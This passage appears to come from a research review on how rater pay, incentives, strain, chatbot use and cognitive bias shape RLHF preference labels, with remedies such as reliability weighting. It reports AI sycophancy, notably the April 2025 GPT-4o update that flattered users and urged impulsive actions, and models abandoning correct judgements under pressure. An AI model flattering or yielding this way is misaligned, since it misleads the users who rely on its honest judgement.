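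Short trials can miss some benefits of better pay because they usually vary the rate among people who have already signed up for a small job. A vendor that raises its wages might attract more skilled raters, keep them longer, or let them give up a second job.

### Bonuses for accuracy

Bonuses for accurate work, which reward care directly, have also had mixed results. In 2015, Chien-Ju Ho and colleagues found that bonuses improved the quality of some crowd work, such as proofreading, but not all of it. They concluded that a bonus helps only when extra effort can improve the result and the bonus is large enough for workers to notice. Beck and colleagues cite two other trials, from 2011 and 2013, that found no effect.

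Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, paid 307 people £4.50 to label images and offered some of them a £3 bonus for accuracy. The bonus raised accuracy by about 3%, or roughly two percentage points.

Clear instructions made a bigger difference. Some participants worked from explicit rules, comparable to a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, and others from vague standards, comparable to a ban on "excessive speed". Those with rules were 14% more accurate. People with both rules and a bonus did best, but they took 3.4 seconds per image, 32% longer than people with neither. Laux and colleagues calculate that rules were the cheaper way to improve accuracy.

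Pay may affect preference rating differently from image labelling. Laux and colleagues cite reviews of psychological research, which agree that financial incentives improve performance on dull tasks but disagree about interesting ones, where payment may weaken a person's own motivation. Preference rating can be dull or interesting, depending on the answers and the rater.

In a much larger experiment, Beck and colleagues found that a smaller bonus did not improve accuracy. They hired 2,784 US residents on Prolific to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and decided whether the figure was right. The researchers had chosen the figures and made some of them wrong on purpose. Half of the participants were told that the most accurate 10% would receive £0.75 on top of the basic £1.95,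 but this half was no more accurate than the other.

For someone with an average chance of winning, that bonus was worth 7.5p, or about 4% of the basic pay. Beck and colleagues suggest that it may have been too small or seemed out of reach, but they also think participants may already have been doing their best. The kinds of mistakes participants caught partly support this second explanation. They caught 82% of figures with wrong digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of mistakes that required an understanding of the accounting rules. A bonus can't give workers knowledge they lack, and the same would apply to a rater who has to judge a proof she can't follow.

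Some people also misjudge what they are good at. In *Cognitive Bias and Reassignment*, Gao, Xiong and colleagues studied a Chinese-language platform that rewards contributors when reviewers accept their questions and ratings. People with doctorates made up about 82% of the participants in one reasoning task. Reviewers accepted only 43% of their entries in that task, compared with 51% overall. The reward did not steer them away from a task they did relatively badly on, though they may have enjoyed it.

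### When one verdict takes more work

*Bias in the Loop* also tested what happens when one verdict takes more effort than the other. Half of the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they called the AI's figure wrong, while the others only had to click.

Participants who had to supply a correction marked fewer figures as wrong. They missed more mistakes but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their accuracy was no worse than that of the other participants (68% against 66%). The difference disappeared when Beck and colleagues adjusted for participants' characteristics and time on the task.

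The extra work changed the direction of the errors more than their number. Raters became more inclined to accept whatever the AI had suggested, but an employer who looked only at accuracy would have seen no harm.

Choosing between two answers usually takes one click either way, so this effect should be weaker in ordinary preference rating. But in some tasks, one verdict takes more work than another. On the platform that Gao and colleagues studied, contributors pick the best of three answers but have to write their own if none is good enough, so a contributor in a hurry has a reason to accept a mediocre answer. A form that asks for a written explanation only after a low score would similarly tempt raters to avoid low scores. Beck and colleagues recommend having different people judge and correct the answers.

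### Hidden effort

Economists treat this kind of problem as one of hidden effort, with the developer as the principal and the rater as the agent. The developer can see the rater's labels but not how much care went into them. If careful work is tiring and pays no more than guessing, a purely self-interested rater will guess more often. The developer can respond by checking some labels and tying pay to the results.

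*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies this account to preference labels. In its model, a rater judges a share $\eta$ of the pairs carefully and tosses a coin for the rest. A rater who judges 80% of the pairs carefully ($\eta = 0.8$) therefore has the same effect as a fully careful rater with 10% of her labels flipped at random.

The usual check is to have an expert label some of the same pairs. Let $p$ be the chance that a careful rater prefers answer A, and $p_e$ the chance that the expert does. The two will agree with probability

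$$\frac12 + 2\eta\left(p - \frac12\right)\left(p_e - \frac12\right)$$

If both chances are 95%, a careful rater agrees with the expert about 90% of the time and a coin-tosser 50%, so the check works well. If both are 60%, the careful rater agrees only 52% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from the coin-tosser's 50%, because careful people often disagree about such pairs. On three of the four public datasets the researchers examined, judging one rater reasonably reliably would take 100 to 500 checked labels, even under favourable assumptions. They consider this impractical for someone who produces 1,000 labels a week.

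Their alternative is to show each rater some pairs twice. The chance that her two labels match is

$$\frac12 + \frac{\eta(1-\delta)}{2}$$

where $\delta$ allows for careful raters who change their minds. With $\delta = 0.02$, a fully careful rater matches herself 99% of the time, and one who is careful on 80% of pairs does so 89% of the time. It no longer matters whether she shares the expert's taste.

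The method depends on careless raters choosing at random. A rater who always picks the longer answer without reading it will make the same choice every time and pass the check. Paying her for consistency might even lead her to adopt such a rule. If other raters did the same, the payment scheme would replace random error with a shared bias.

*How Humans Help LLMs* also compares two ways of basing pay on the checks: a fixed bonus for anyone who passes a threshold, and pay that rises steadily with the share of checks passed. With a fixed bonus, a rater who is sure of passing can ease off until she is only just sure of it. The researchers measure how far each scheme falls short of an ideal in which the developer can observe effort directly. With $n$ checks, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n\log n}$ for the fixed bonus and $1/n$ for rising pay. Four times as many checks would therefore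 cut the shortfall to a little under half with the fixed bonus and to a quarter with rising pay.

These results are proofs about an idealised rater who dislikes risk and weighs money against effort. The researchers illustrate them with public datasets and with simulations in which they chose how much the rater values money and dislikes effort. The simulations confirm the mathematics but can't show how real raters would respond to either scheme.

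### Gold questions

A follow-up by much of the same team did involve paid raters. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that a good gold question has an almost certain answer and looks like the rest of the work. They find such questions by choosing the pairs on which a reward model is most confident. They recommend using at least a few dozen, because raters may learn to recognise a small set.

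The researchers hired 90 people on Prolific to pick the safer answer in each of nine pairs, two of which were checks. For half the raters, the checks were gold questions that looked like any other pair. The other half got the same two pairs with an added line telling them which answer to select. Everyone could earn a bonus worth half the basic pay by passing both checks.

| Type of check | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, raters who passed | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, raters who failed |
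|---|---|---|
| Gold question | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Instruction to select an answer | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The gold questions separated better raters from worse ones slightly more clearly, with a gap of 11 points instead of 7. The difference between the two gaps is less than a third of a question per rater, and with 45 people in each group it could easily be chance.

Liu and colleagues suggest that gold questions also influence raters' behavior more strongly, but the experiment can't establish this. Every group had a bonus, so the experiment compared two ways of identifying good raters and didn't test whether the bonus improved anyone's work. A rater who tried hard may also have failed the gold questions because she was poor at judging safety.

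### Time per task

Beck and colleagues found almost no correlation between the time participants spent and their accuracy. After the researchers adjusted for other characteristics, slower participants were somewhat more accurate. They caught more mistakes but also rejected more correct figures.

Neither finding shows the effect of a time limit, because participants set their own pace, and a slow participant may be careful, confused or distracted. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment worked under a strict time limit and made many errors, but the experiment had no comparison group with more time.

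A time limit could also change the kind of mistakes raters make. Beck and colleagues cite research from 2022 in which an AI's suggestion anchored people more strongly when they had less time to decide. A rating tool that displays a suggested score might therefore do more harm when raters are in a hurry, and their errors would lean towards the suggestion. Hurried raters might plausibly also rely more on length or a confident tone, but these experiments did not test that.

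### Fatigue and distress

Ten tables are too few to tire most people out, and Beck and colleagues acknowledge that their task may have been too short to show fatigue. Participants spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each later one. They may have sped up because they became less careful, or just because they had learned how to do the task.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 30 September 2026) proposes that lasting strain changes what raters prefer. It includes a plan for testing this hypothesis but no new data.

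The hypothesis is that distressing content and harsh conditions might gradually change a rater's mood, attention and control over her emotions while she works. She might then favour answers that acknowledge a user's feelings at once, offer unconditional reassurance and put off practical advice. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk call this style "survival level emotional authenticity".

The researchers give an example of how a modest change among some raters could affect the trained model. If strain affected 20% of labels and made the rater 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer, an even split between two answers would become 53 to 47. The comforting answer would then lead by about 0.12 on the reward model's scale, and RLHF with a penalty strength of 0.1 would multiply its odds by about 3.3. The 20% and the 15 points are illustrative, and nobody has measured either.

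When raters share an office, a schedule and a supply of upsetting material, their labels may also shift together. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the labels would be only as informative as those of about 48 independent raters. The correlation would make the average shift harder to measure precisely, but it would not make the shift larger.

The paper makes five predictions:

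- Raters' preference for reassuring answers grows with their total exposure to distressing content.
- The comforting style is strongest in a model's answers about trauma and loneliness, and weakest in its answers to factual questions.
- Models whose raters worked under different conditions differ most on emotional prompts.
- When a user is in distress, affected models offer more reassurance relative to advice than models trained under standard conditions.
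- On borderline safety prompts, such as a mention of suicidal thoughts, affected models are more likely to offer support than a standard refusal.

Only the first prediction concerns the raters, and testing it would require records that vendors and developers keep private. The others concern the finished models, which might be comforting for reasons unrelated to the raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that a company may deliberately design a warm chatbot. They contrast their second prediction with a model that is equally warm on every subject, but this is a weak comparison because any sensible developer would want more warmth for a grieving user than for someone asking about tax.

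It is also uncertain which way strain would shift raters' preferences. A distressed rater might want comforting answers, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect from psychological work on attachment, but an exhausted one might lose patience with them. Most of the evidence of psychological harm comes from content moderation. The researchers suggest that strain could carry over when the same people move between moderation and preference rating, or arise during rating itself when prompts involve abuse or self-harm. They say public evidence does not show how often either happens.

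Their planned pilot would compare three training stages of one open model to see whether software can measure the comforting style reliably. GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for one of those stages, so even a clear increase in the style would not be evidence that strained human raters caused it.

A company that records who made each label and when could check whether a rater's choices drift during a long session or after a run of disturbing prompts, and whether colleagues' choices drift at the same time. It would need to rule out other causes, such as changes in the instructions, the prompt topics and the models that wrote the answers.

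### Handing the task to a chatbot

Some workers avoid the effort by using a chatbot. In 2023, Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues had workers on Mechanical Turk summarise research abstracts. They estimated from keystrokes and a detector for machine-written text that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model. A follow-up study the same year estimated that about 30% of workers used one when given no instructions about it. That share fell by about half when the researchers asked workers not to use one and made copying text harder.

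These figures are three years old and come from a writing task. A rater who only has to click on one of two answers has less to gain from a chatbot, unless the answers are long or she also has to write an explanation. The figures therefore can't show how many preference labels come from chatbots today.

Complaints about careless work on rating platforms don't settle this either. Liu and colleagues quote a Reddit user who claimed to have earned almost $2,000 on Outlier and complained that other people there tried to cheat the system. One anonymous post can't show how common cheating is, and this one doesn't mention chatbots. Some raters who use chatbots may be following instructions, like the GlobalLogic rater who was told to ask Gemini about anything he didn't know.

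Chatbot use could make raters' mistakes more alike. Beck and colleagues cite a 2010 study of language labelling in which people who corrected a machine's suggestions made more systematic errors than people who worked unaided. In their own experiment, participants with a favourable view of AI let more of its supposed mistakes through. If many raters consulted the same chatbot, their labels might agree because they reflected the chatbot's preferences, and a developer might mistake that agreement for careful work.

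The usual checks might not catch raters who use a chatbot. A chatbot may well give the same verdict twice and so pass a self-consistency test. It would probably also do well on gold questions that the developer selected because a reward model gave the answer with high confidence. A bonus for passing such checks could give raters another reason to use a chatbot.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have randomly varied raters' pay or time and then trained a model on the resulting labels. Pay trials measure the quality of raters' work without training a model on it, while experiments that train models on flipped labels use errors the researchers introduced themselves. To combine these findings, researchers would need to know how many errors poor conditions add and whether those errors tend to go in one direction.

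Whether labelling errors are random or favour one kind of answer could matter more than how many there are. Suppose low pay raised the share of randomly flipped labels from 20% to 22%, a change about as large as the effect of the bonus in the image-labelling trial. On close pairs, a developer could make up for the lost information by collecting about 15% more labels. But if hurried raters became three points more likely to choose the longer answer, collecting more labels would not remove that bias.

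Researchers could test the effects of pay, time limits and strain directly by giving the same pairs of answers to randomly chosen groups of raters. Some groups would have three minutes per pair and others fifteen, with different pay schemes within each group. The researchers would then train one model on each group's labels, using equal numbers of labels, and have independent experts compare the models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. The trial would have to run for weeks, since a session of ten items can't reproduce the effects of a full-time job.

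## Signs of rater bias in released models

When a released model flatters its users or overuses a word, people often blame the raters who helped train it. To check this, researchers have to work backwards from the finished model and rule out everything else in its training that could have caused the trait.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it started restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

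The GPT‑4o update combined several changes, including new uses of memory, fresher data and an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI's earlier, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

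Adding a new signal can have this effect even if the main one stays the same. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.4 higher than a flattering one, and users' clicks favour the flattering answer by 0.6. The honest answer still leads by 0.1 if clicks count half as much as the main signal, but the flattering answer leads by 0.2 if the two count equally.

OpenAI has the data to judge what went wrong, but it has not published a test that removes one change at a time. Its account also concerns users, not paid raters. A user who clicks thumbs-up judges a single answer to her own question, without instructions, and most people can ignore the buttons. A paid rater usually compares two answers to someone else's question under written guidelines. The episode is consistent with Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that people reward agreement more when they judge answers to their own prompts,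 but does not test that conjecture.

OpenAI does not say what data the main reward signal was trained on. If that data came from paid raters, their labels were helping to limit the flattery.

Users' tastes also affected OpenAI's final check before launch. The company gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their clicks, side-by-side choices and usage, and they seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy and went with the users' feedback. A check that uses the same kind of feedback as training is unlikely to reveal a bias in that feedback.

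### Sycophancy in later models

After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process. In a more recent independent study, Wu tested fifteen models from eight providers, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick. Wu had each model choose the better of two answers, then pressured it to change its choice. Wu excluded two models because their tests were flawed. Among the other thirteen, the median rate of giving in was 91.4%.

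When the experimenter calmly told the models that they had chosen the other answer, nine of the fifteen accepted this false claim no more than 1.5% of the time. They could tell what they had chosen, so forgetting does not explain why they abandoned it under pressure.

The 91.4% is not a general rate of sycophancy, because giving way on which of two chat replies is better is a milder fault than endorsing a false medical claim. All fifteen models date from 2025 or earlier, and several are small, cheap versions, so the result may not apply to the leading models of late 2026. Wu also did not test the same models before and after preference training, so the raters' part in the result is unknown. Shapira and colleagues similarly describe most earlier evidence that RLHF strengthens sycophancy as observational, and say it is often unclear whether the learned reward or the training algorithm is responsible.

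### "Delve" and the raters' English

After ChatGPT's release, words such as "delve", "intricate" and "underscore" became much more common in scientific abstracts. As a possible explanation, the journalist Alex Hern suggested in 2024 that the words might be more common in the English of the people who gave feedback on the model, such as Nigerian English.

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, checked this for 21 words that had spread through abstracts and that ChatGPT-3.5 overused. They searched the International Corpus of English, which covers many national varieties, and found no sign that the words were especially common in any of them. This is weak evidence against the idea, because the corpus has only about a million words for most varieties. A word used three times per million would appear about three times in such a sample, too few for a useful comparison.

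Raters could still like the words for some other reason. Juzek and Ward asked 201 people in India to compare abstracts with and without them, and found no clear preference overall. When "delve" appeared in the first sentence, participants chose the version without these words about 58% of the time. The researchers suspect participants had already learned to associate "delve" with AI. They also think forcing ChatGPT to use particular words may have made some abstracts worse.

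Juzek and Ward (2025) designed a larger experiment to avoid that problem in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*. They first compared a small Llama model before and after instruction and preference training. The later version used "underscore" 125 times per million words, up from 4, and "nuanced" 51 times, up from 0.6. They then had the later version write hundreds of versions of each of 50 abstracts, and picked 30 pairs of similar length in which one abstract had many of the words it overused and the other had few.

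The 400 participants came from countries in the Global South, where developers often hire raters, and 90% were from Africa. Juzek and Ward excluded 187 of them, mostly for failing attention checks. The others chose the version with more of the favoured words 52.4% of the time.

The researchers call this a significant and systematic preference, but their statistics are less conclusive. The main test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although they came from 213 people judging the same 30 pairs. A second analysis accounts for this, but it tests whether the share differs from zero when it should test against 50%. Its published figures imply a 95% interval of about 49% to 55%, so there may have been no preference.

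Even if the 52.4% preference is real, it would explain only part of the change in Llama's vocabulary. It would multiply the odds of the wordier style by about 2.6 in the ideal solution to RLHF with a penalty strength of 0.1, but the use of "underscore" rose 29-fold. The use of "nuanced" rose even more. Yet when the version with more of the favoured words contained "nuanced", participants chose it only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. They may have recognised "nuanced" as an AI word. If so, people recruited now can't show what raters liked before ChatGPT made such words notorious.

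The experiment also provides no direct evidence about "delve", because Juzek and Ward removed every abstract that contained it or another of the best-known AI words. They suggest that hurried raters may treat certain words as a sign of quality, or that younger raters may prefer words that were already becoming more popular. They did not test either explanation.

### The lighthouse keeper

The training data for OLMo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, are public, so researchers can search them for the source of a habit, which they can't do for most models. Hamilton and Mimno (2026) used these data in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* to investigate why models keep generating similar stories.

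They gave four models, including OLMo, simple prompts such as "Write a story" and collected 20,000 stories. At least one of just 11 words appeared in 88.3% of them. About half of the stories mentioned a lighthouse, and over a quarter had a character called Elias. Hamilton and Mimno then searched for the 11 words in the stories that OLMo 3 had seen after its first stage of training:

| Stage of training | Stories | Share with at least one of the words |
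|---|---|---|
| Imitating example answers | 68,674 | 3.0% |
| DPO on preference pairs | 6,876 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 10.9% |

Hamilton and Mimno found 3,053 such stories among 78,958. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, call this "an end-to-end attribution" of the pattern to its source documents. Hamilton and Mimno make a weaker claim. They say that word frequency in the data can't explain the pattern, since "Elias" appears about 53 times per million words in the training stories and 2,428 times in the generated ones. They did not retrain OLMo without the 3,053 stories to see whether the lighthouses would disappear from its stories.

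The higher share of lighthouses in the DPO data does not by itself show that the preference labels led the model to favour them, because Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred answer in each pair. If lighthouses were just as common in the rejected answers, the labels would not push the model toward them. The public data includes the rejected answers, so this can be checked.

Other explanations don't involve raters' tastes. Many of the training stories contain copyrighted characters or adult content, and Hamilton and Mimno speculate that safety training steers the model away from these and towards harmless characters such as lighthouse keepers. Another possibility is that fan fiction and other stories written to detailed requests have little influence on what a model writes when a user asks only for "a story". The few training examples with equally vague prompts could then have a disproportionate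 influence.

Which names a model overuses may not matter much. Mozo Quesada and colleagues tested 20 models and found that when a prompt banned the usual names, the models started to overuse new ones. A developer who removed the name Elias from the training data might end up with a model that overuses a different name.

### Human-like biases without preference labels

Some models make the same irrational choices as people, which could suggest that they learned them from raters. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) tested models for several such biases, including the certainty effect and belief bias. The certainty effect appears when people choose between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000. They tend to choose the first, but when both chances are quadrupled, to 80% and 100%, they tend to switch to the second, although the first still has the higher average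 payoff. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of by its logic.

Each model's score measures how much the tempting feature changed its choices, from 0 for no bias to 1 for the strongest possible bias in the same direction as humans.

| Model | Certainty effect | Belief bias, invalid arguments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, before tuning | 0.00 | 0.04 |
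| GPT-3.5, instruction tuning | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| GPT-3.5, instruction tuning and RLHF | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Mistral, before tuning | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Mistral, instruction tuning | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| T5, before tuning | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| T5, instruction tuning | 0.17 | 0.39 |

Instruction tuning trains a model to imitate example answers to requests. It uses no preference labels, so the Mistral and T5 results show that these biases can appear without anyone comparing answers. The only evidence in the table that RLHF increases these biases comes from the two GPT-3.5 models, and OpenAI has not published all the differences between those models.

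A bias score near zero before tuning doesn't prove that a model is rational. In a test about choosing between products, the original GPT-3 nearly always picked the last option, whatever it was. A model whose answers don't depend on the question's content can't show a human-like bias. Among the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models, those that were better at logic also had higher belief-bias scores. Tuning may therefore have revealed a bias that the models had already learned from human writing.

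Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested whether a model's biases come from its instruction data by swapping the data of two models, OLMo and T5. They tuned each model on each dataset three times and measured 32 biases. Models tuned on the same data had less similar biases than models with the same pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Publicly available versions of Llama 2 and Mistral showed the same pattern.

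The grouping was loose, however. On a scale from 0 (overlapping groups) to 1 (perfectly separate groups), grouping by pretraining scored 0.10 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.03. OLMo and T5 also differ in design and size, so pretraining data may not account for all of the difference. The researchers swapped only instruction data, so they did not test how much preference labels would change the biases. Still, their result makes it unsafe to blame raters for a model's bias just because people have it too.

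### Why the cause is hard to isolate

Some faulty labels don't come from human raters. For example, the scoring bug in UltraFeedback that Wu mentions distorted ratings that GPT-4 had produced. If a model trained on those ratings had developed an odd habit, people might well have suspected biased human raters, but better pay or clearer instructions for raters would not have fixed it.

Habits can also pass from one model to another. OpenAI says it trains models on ideal answers "written by humans or existing models" before it applies its reward signals. A new model could pick up words that an older model uses often this way, even if the new model's raters disliked them. Two companies' models may therefore share a habit even when their raters have nothing in common.

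Outsiders can sometimes compare versions of a model from before and after the later stages of training, as Juzek and Ward did with Llama. But the two versions differed in instruction tuning, safety training and tool-use training as well as preference training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preference training. Research on punctuation has the same problem. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) links differences in how often models use em dashes to "RLHF", but acknowledges that the term is shorthand for many differences between developers, including training data, written rules for the model and default instructions.

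Few developers release their preference labels. Without them, researchers can't check whether raters favoured a trait or whether the rejected answers had it just as often. Juzek and Ward also could not find out who had rated ChatGPT's answers.

Even with the preference labels, it may be hard to tell where a model's style came from, because several stages of training may encourage the same one. The people who write example answers may like the same confident, tidy style as the raters who later compare answers. If a developer removed the raters' preference for that style from the labels, the model might still learn it from the examples. Researchers with an open model could separate the effects of the examples and the labels by training four copies: one with the original examples and labels, one with only the examples changed, one with only the labels changed, and one with both changed.

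## Trials of remedies for biased and unreliable raters

Some remedies target one known fault. For example, a developer can penalize agreement with the user or add training pairs that count against padding. Other remedies address rater error more generally, by allowing for it in the mathematics, trusting some raters more than others, redesigning the task, or replacing crowd workers.

### The rationality parameter

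The Bradley-Terry model already allows for mistakes, because it expects raters to pick the lower-scoring answer some of the time. A more general version adds a number $b$, the rationality parameter, which sets how often they do so:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-b(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Most papers write $b$ as $\beta$, but it is different from the penalty strength of the same name. A rater with a $b$ of 0 chooses between answers at random. As $b$ grows, she picks the higher-scoring answer more reliably. In ordinary reward models, $b$ is 1 for every label.

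If 73% of raters prefer A, the score gap is 1 when $b$ is 1 and 2 when $b$ is 0.5, because less rational raters would produce the same majority only if A's score lead were larger. But changing $b$ for all labels only multiplies every gap by the same factor, and a developer could undo that by changing the penalty strength.

The parameter $b$ matters more when it differs between labels. Suppose three raters choose B because it is longer, and a fourth, who has checked the facts, chooses A. If $b$ is 1 for everyone, B leads by 1.1. If the developer lowers $b$ to 0.1 for the three who chose by length, A leads by about 1.6. A leads whenever $b$ for those three is below one third.

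This method can therefore correct a bias that most raters share, which collecting more labels can't do. But the developer has to know which labels reflect the bias.

### Why choices alone can't reveal a bias

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that nobody can work out people's preferences from their choices alone. A rater who always picks the longer answer may like long answers, may prefer short ones but choose wrongly every time, or may have no preference and be following a rule. All three explanations predict the same choices on every future pair, so watching her for longer would not show which is right.

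Scientists often deal with this kind of problem by favouring the simplest explanation, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. By this measure, the explanation that a rater wants the opposite of what she seems to want is about as simple as the sensible one, since it only reverses both her preferences and how she acts on them. The explanation that she has no preferences is among the simplest of all, because it only has to describe her behaviour.

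A believable explanation has to include much more. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. To work out what those people really wanted, an observer would need to know the size of the bias for each product.

The argument has some weak points. The result about simplicity holds only for a "reasonable" programming language, and nobody has defined "reasonable" precisely. Armstrong and Mindermann also give only informal arguments for their conjecture that believable explanations are more complicated.

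Armstrong and Mindermann don't consider the problem hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and where others go wrong, and these judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share some assumptions they did not learn from observing behaviour. They hope that a few such assumptions would be enough to infer the rest from data.

For preference labels, the assumptions could be fairly modest. The standard Bradley-Terry model already assumes that raters choose the better answer more often than not, which rules out raters who are always wrong. A developer could also assume that nobody wants padding for its own sake, or supply the right answers to a small set of pairs. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 paper by Lawrence Chan and colleagues as evidence that modelling the particular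 ways people are irrational can improve estimates of what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because they involve a judgement about what counts as a mistake. A reader who likes long explanations, for example, might dispute the assumption about padding.

### Reducing the influence of biased choices

Horter and colleagues use an LLM judge to set the rationality parameter separately for each label. The judge reads the prompt, the two answers and the rater's choice, and estimates the probability $D$ that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The parameter is then

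$$b = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\theta - D)}}$$

where $\theta$ is a threshold and $k$ sets how sharply $b$ falls once $D$ passes it. On the larger of their two datasets, $\theta$ was 0.4 and $k$ was 30, so the formula worked almost like a switch. A label with $D$ at 0.3 got a $b$ of 0.95, and one with $D$ at 0.5 got 0.05.

Both datasets contain questions designed to trigger biases. In a famous example, people read that Linda is outspoken and cares about social justice, then judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second, although it can't be more likely than the first. Horter and colleagues turned each question into a pair with one biased and one unbiased answer. They simulated the labels, making the biased answer win three times out of four, and then trained a reward model and a 7-billion-parameter policy. The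 table shows how often the policy gave the unbiased answer to new questions.

| Training | Larger dataset, 29 biases | Smaller dataset, 8 biases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 40.9% |
| $b$ fixed at 1 | 1.8% | 9.9% |
| $b$ set by the judge | 67.6% | 49.2% |

On the smaller dataset, which had only 21 test questions, the improvement over the untrained model was not statistically significant.

The poor results with a fixed $b$ were expected because most labels on every question favoured the biased answer and RLHF amplified that majority. Fixing $b$ at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 did no better, as expected if a single value only rescales the scores. The method also helped on the larger dataset when biased and unbiased labels were equally common, raising the share of unbiased answers from 47.9% to 82.7%. With five biased labels for every unbiased one, the share was still 53.5%.

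The judge has to assess the rater's choice as well as the question. In a test on the smaller dataset, Horter and colleagues set $b$ only by how likely the question was to trigger a bias, and the policy gave the unbiased answer just 9.4% of the time. That version gives a rater the same low weight whether they get the Linda question right or wrong.

The method works only for biases that the judge can detect. For the 21 biases that the judge detected more than 85% of the time, the policy gave the unbiased answer over 80 percentage points more often than with a fixed $b$. For the four it detected less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point, so the policy probably still gave biased answers to nearly all the questions involving those biases.

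If there are three biased labels for every sound one, and the judge is equally accurate on both kinds, it must classify more than 75% of them correctly for the sound answer to win. At 70%, it would keep 70 of 100 sound labels but also 90 of 300 biased ones. Horter and colleagues describe the method as fairly insensitive to errors by the judge, even at an accuracy of 57%. But they tested this only by adding noise to the judge's scores and recalculating the weights, without training a model on the result.

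The judge tended to get certain biases backwards on the larger dataset, so the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find these cases and reverse its scores. This small amount of outside knowledge resolved the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

It is uncertain how well the method would work on real preference labels, where biases are harder to spot. A judge can recognise the Linda mistake from logic alone, but it would have to know that a confident statement was false to recognise that a rater had wrongly believed it. A judge that knew this could also label the pair without the rater, and Horter and colleagues did not compare their method with training directly on the judge's verdicts.

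They acknowledge that letting a language model overrule what people say they prefer risks paternalism. They respond that they do so only where psychologists have shown that people choose less rationally. However, people disagree about what is rational. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky of the Allais paradox, a choice between gambles that brings out the certainty effect. Participants disagreed about the rational choice, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side.

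### Weighting raters by their reliability

Another approach is to judge the raters instead of their individual choices. Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. If the first picks A and the others pick B, B wins a simple vote, but A has an 80% chance of being the better answer.

Without an answer key, a developer doesn't know how reliable each rater is. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating this in 1979. It starts by guessing the right answer to each item from the raters' votes, then measures how often each rater matches those answers. It then works out the answers again, giving more weight to raters who matched more often, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

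Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply this to the individual judgements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They estimate how often each rater says "A", "B" or "tie" for each possible right answer, which can reveal, for example, a rater who calls too many ties. They drop any pair whose most likely answer is a tie and weight the rest by how strongly the raters agree, counting reliable raters more. In the version they tested most, an evenly split pair still gets a weight of 0.5, more than half the 0.88 given to a unanimous pair.

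The table shows what each part of the method contributed when the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was trained on MultiPref with DPO. Each figure is the model's win rate against a version of GPT-4 on an automatic benchmark, adjusted for answer length.

| Treatment of the labels | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Simple vote | 35.6% |
| Simple vote, pairs weighted by agreement | 35.8% |
| Simple vote, labels the raters were least sure of removed | 36.1% |
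| Answers inferred from reliability, no weights | 37.5% |
| Answers inferred from reliability, with weights | 38.3% |

Most of the gain came from working out the answers again, and the weights added little on their own. With the new answers, the share of ties rose from 12% to 29% in MultiPref and from 12% to 32% in HelpSteer2, so some of the improvement may come from discarding close pairs, as in the experiment by Gao and colleagues.

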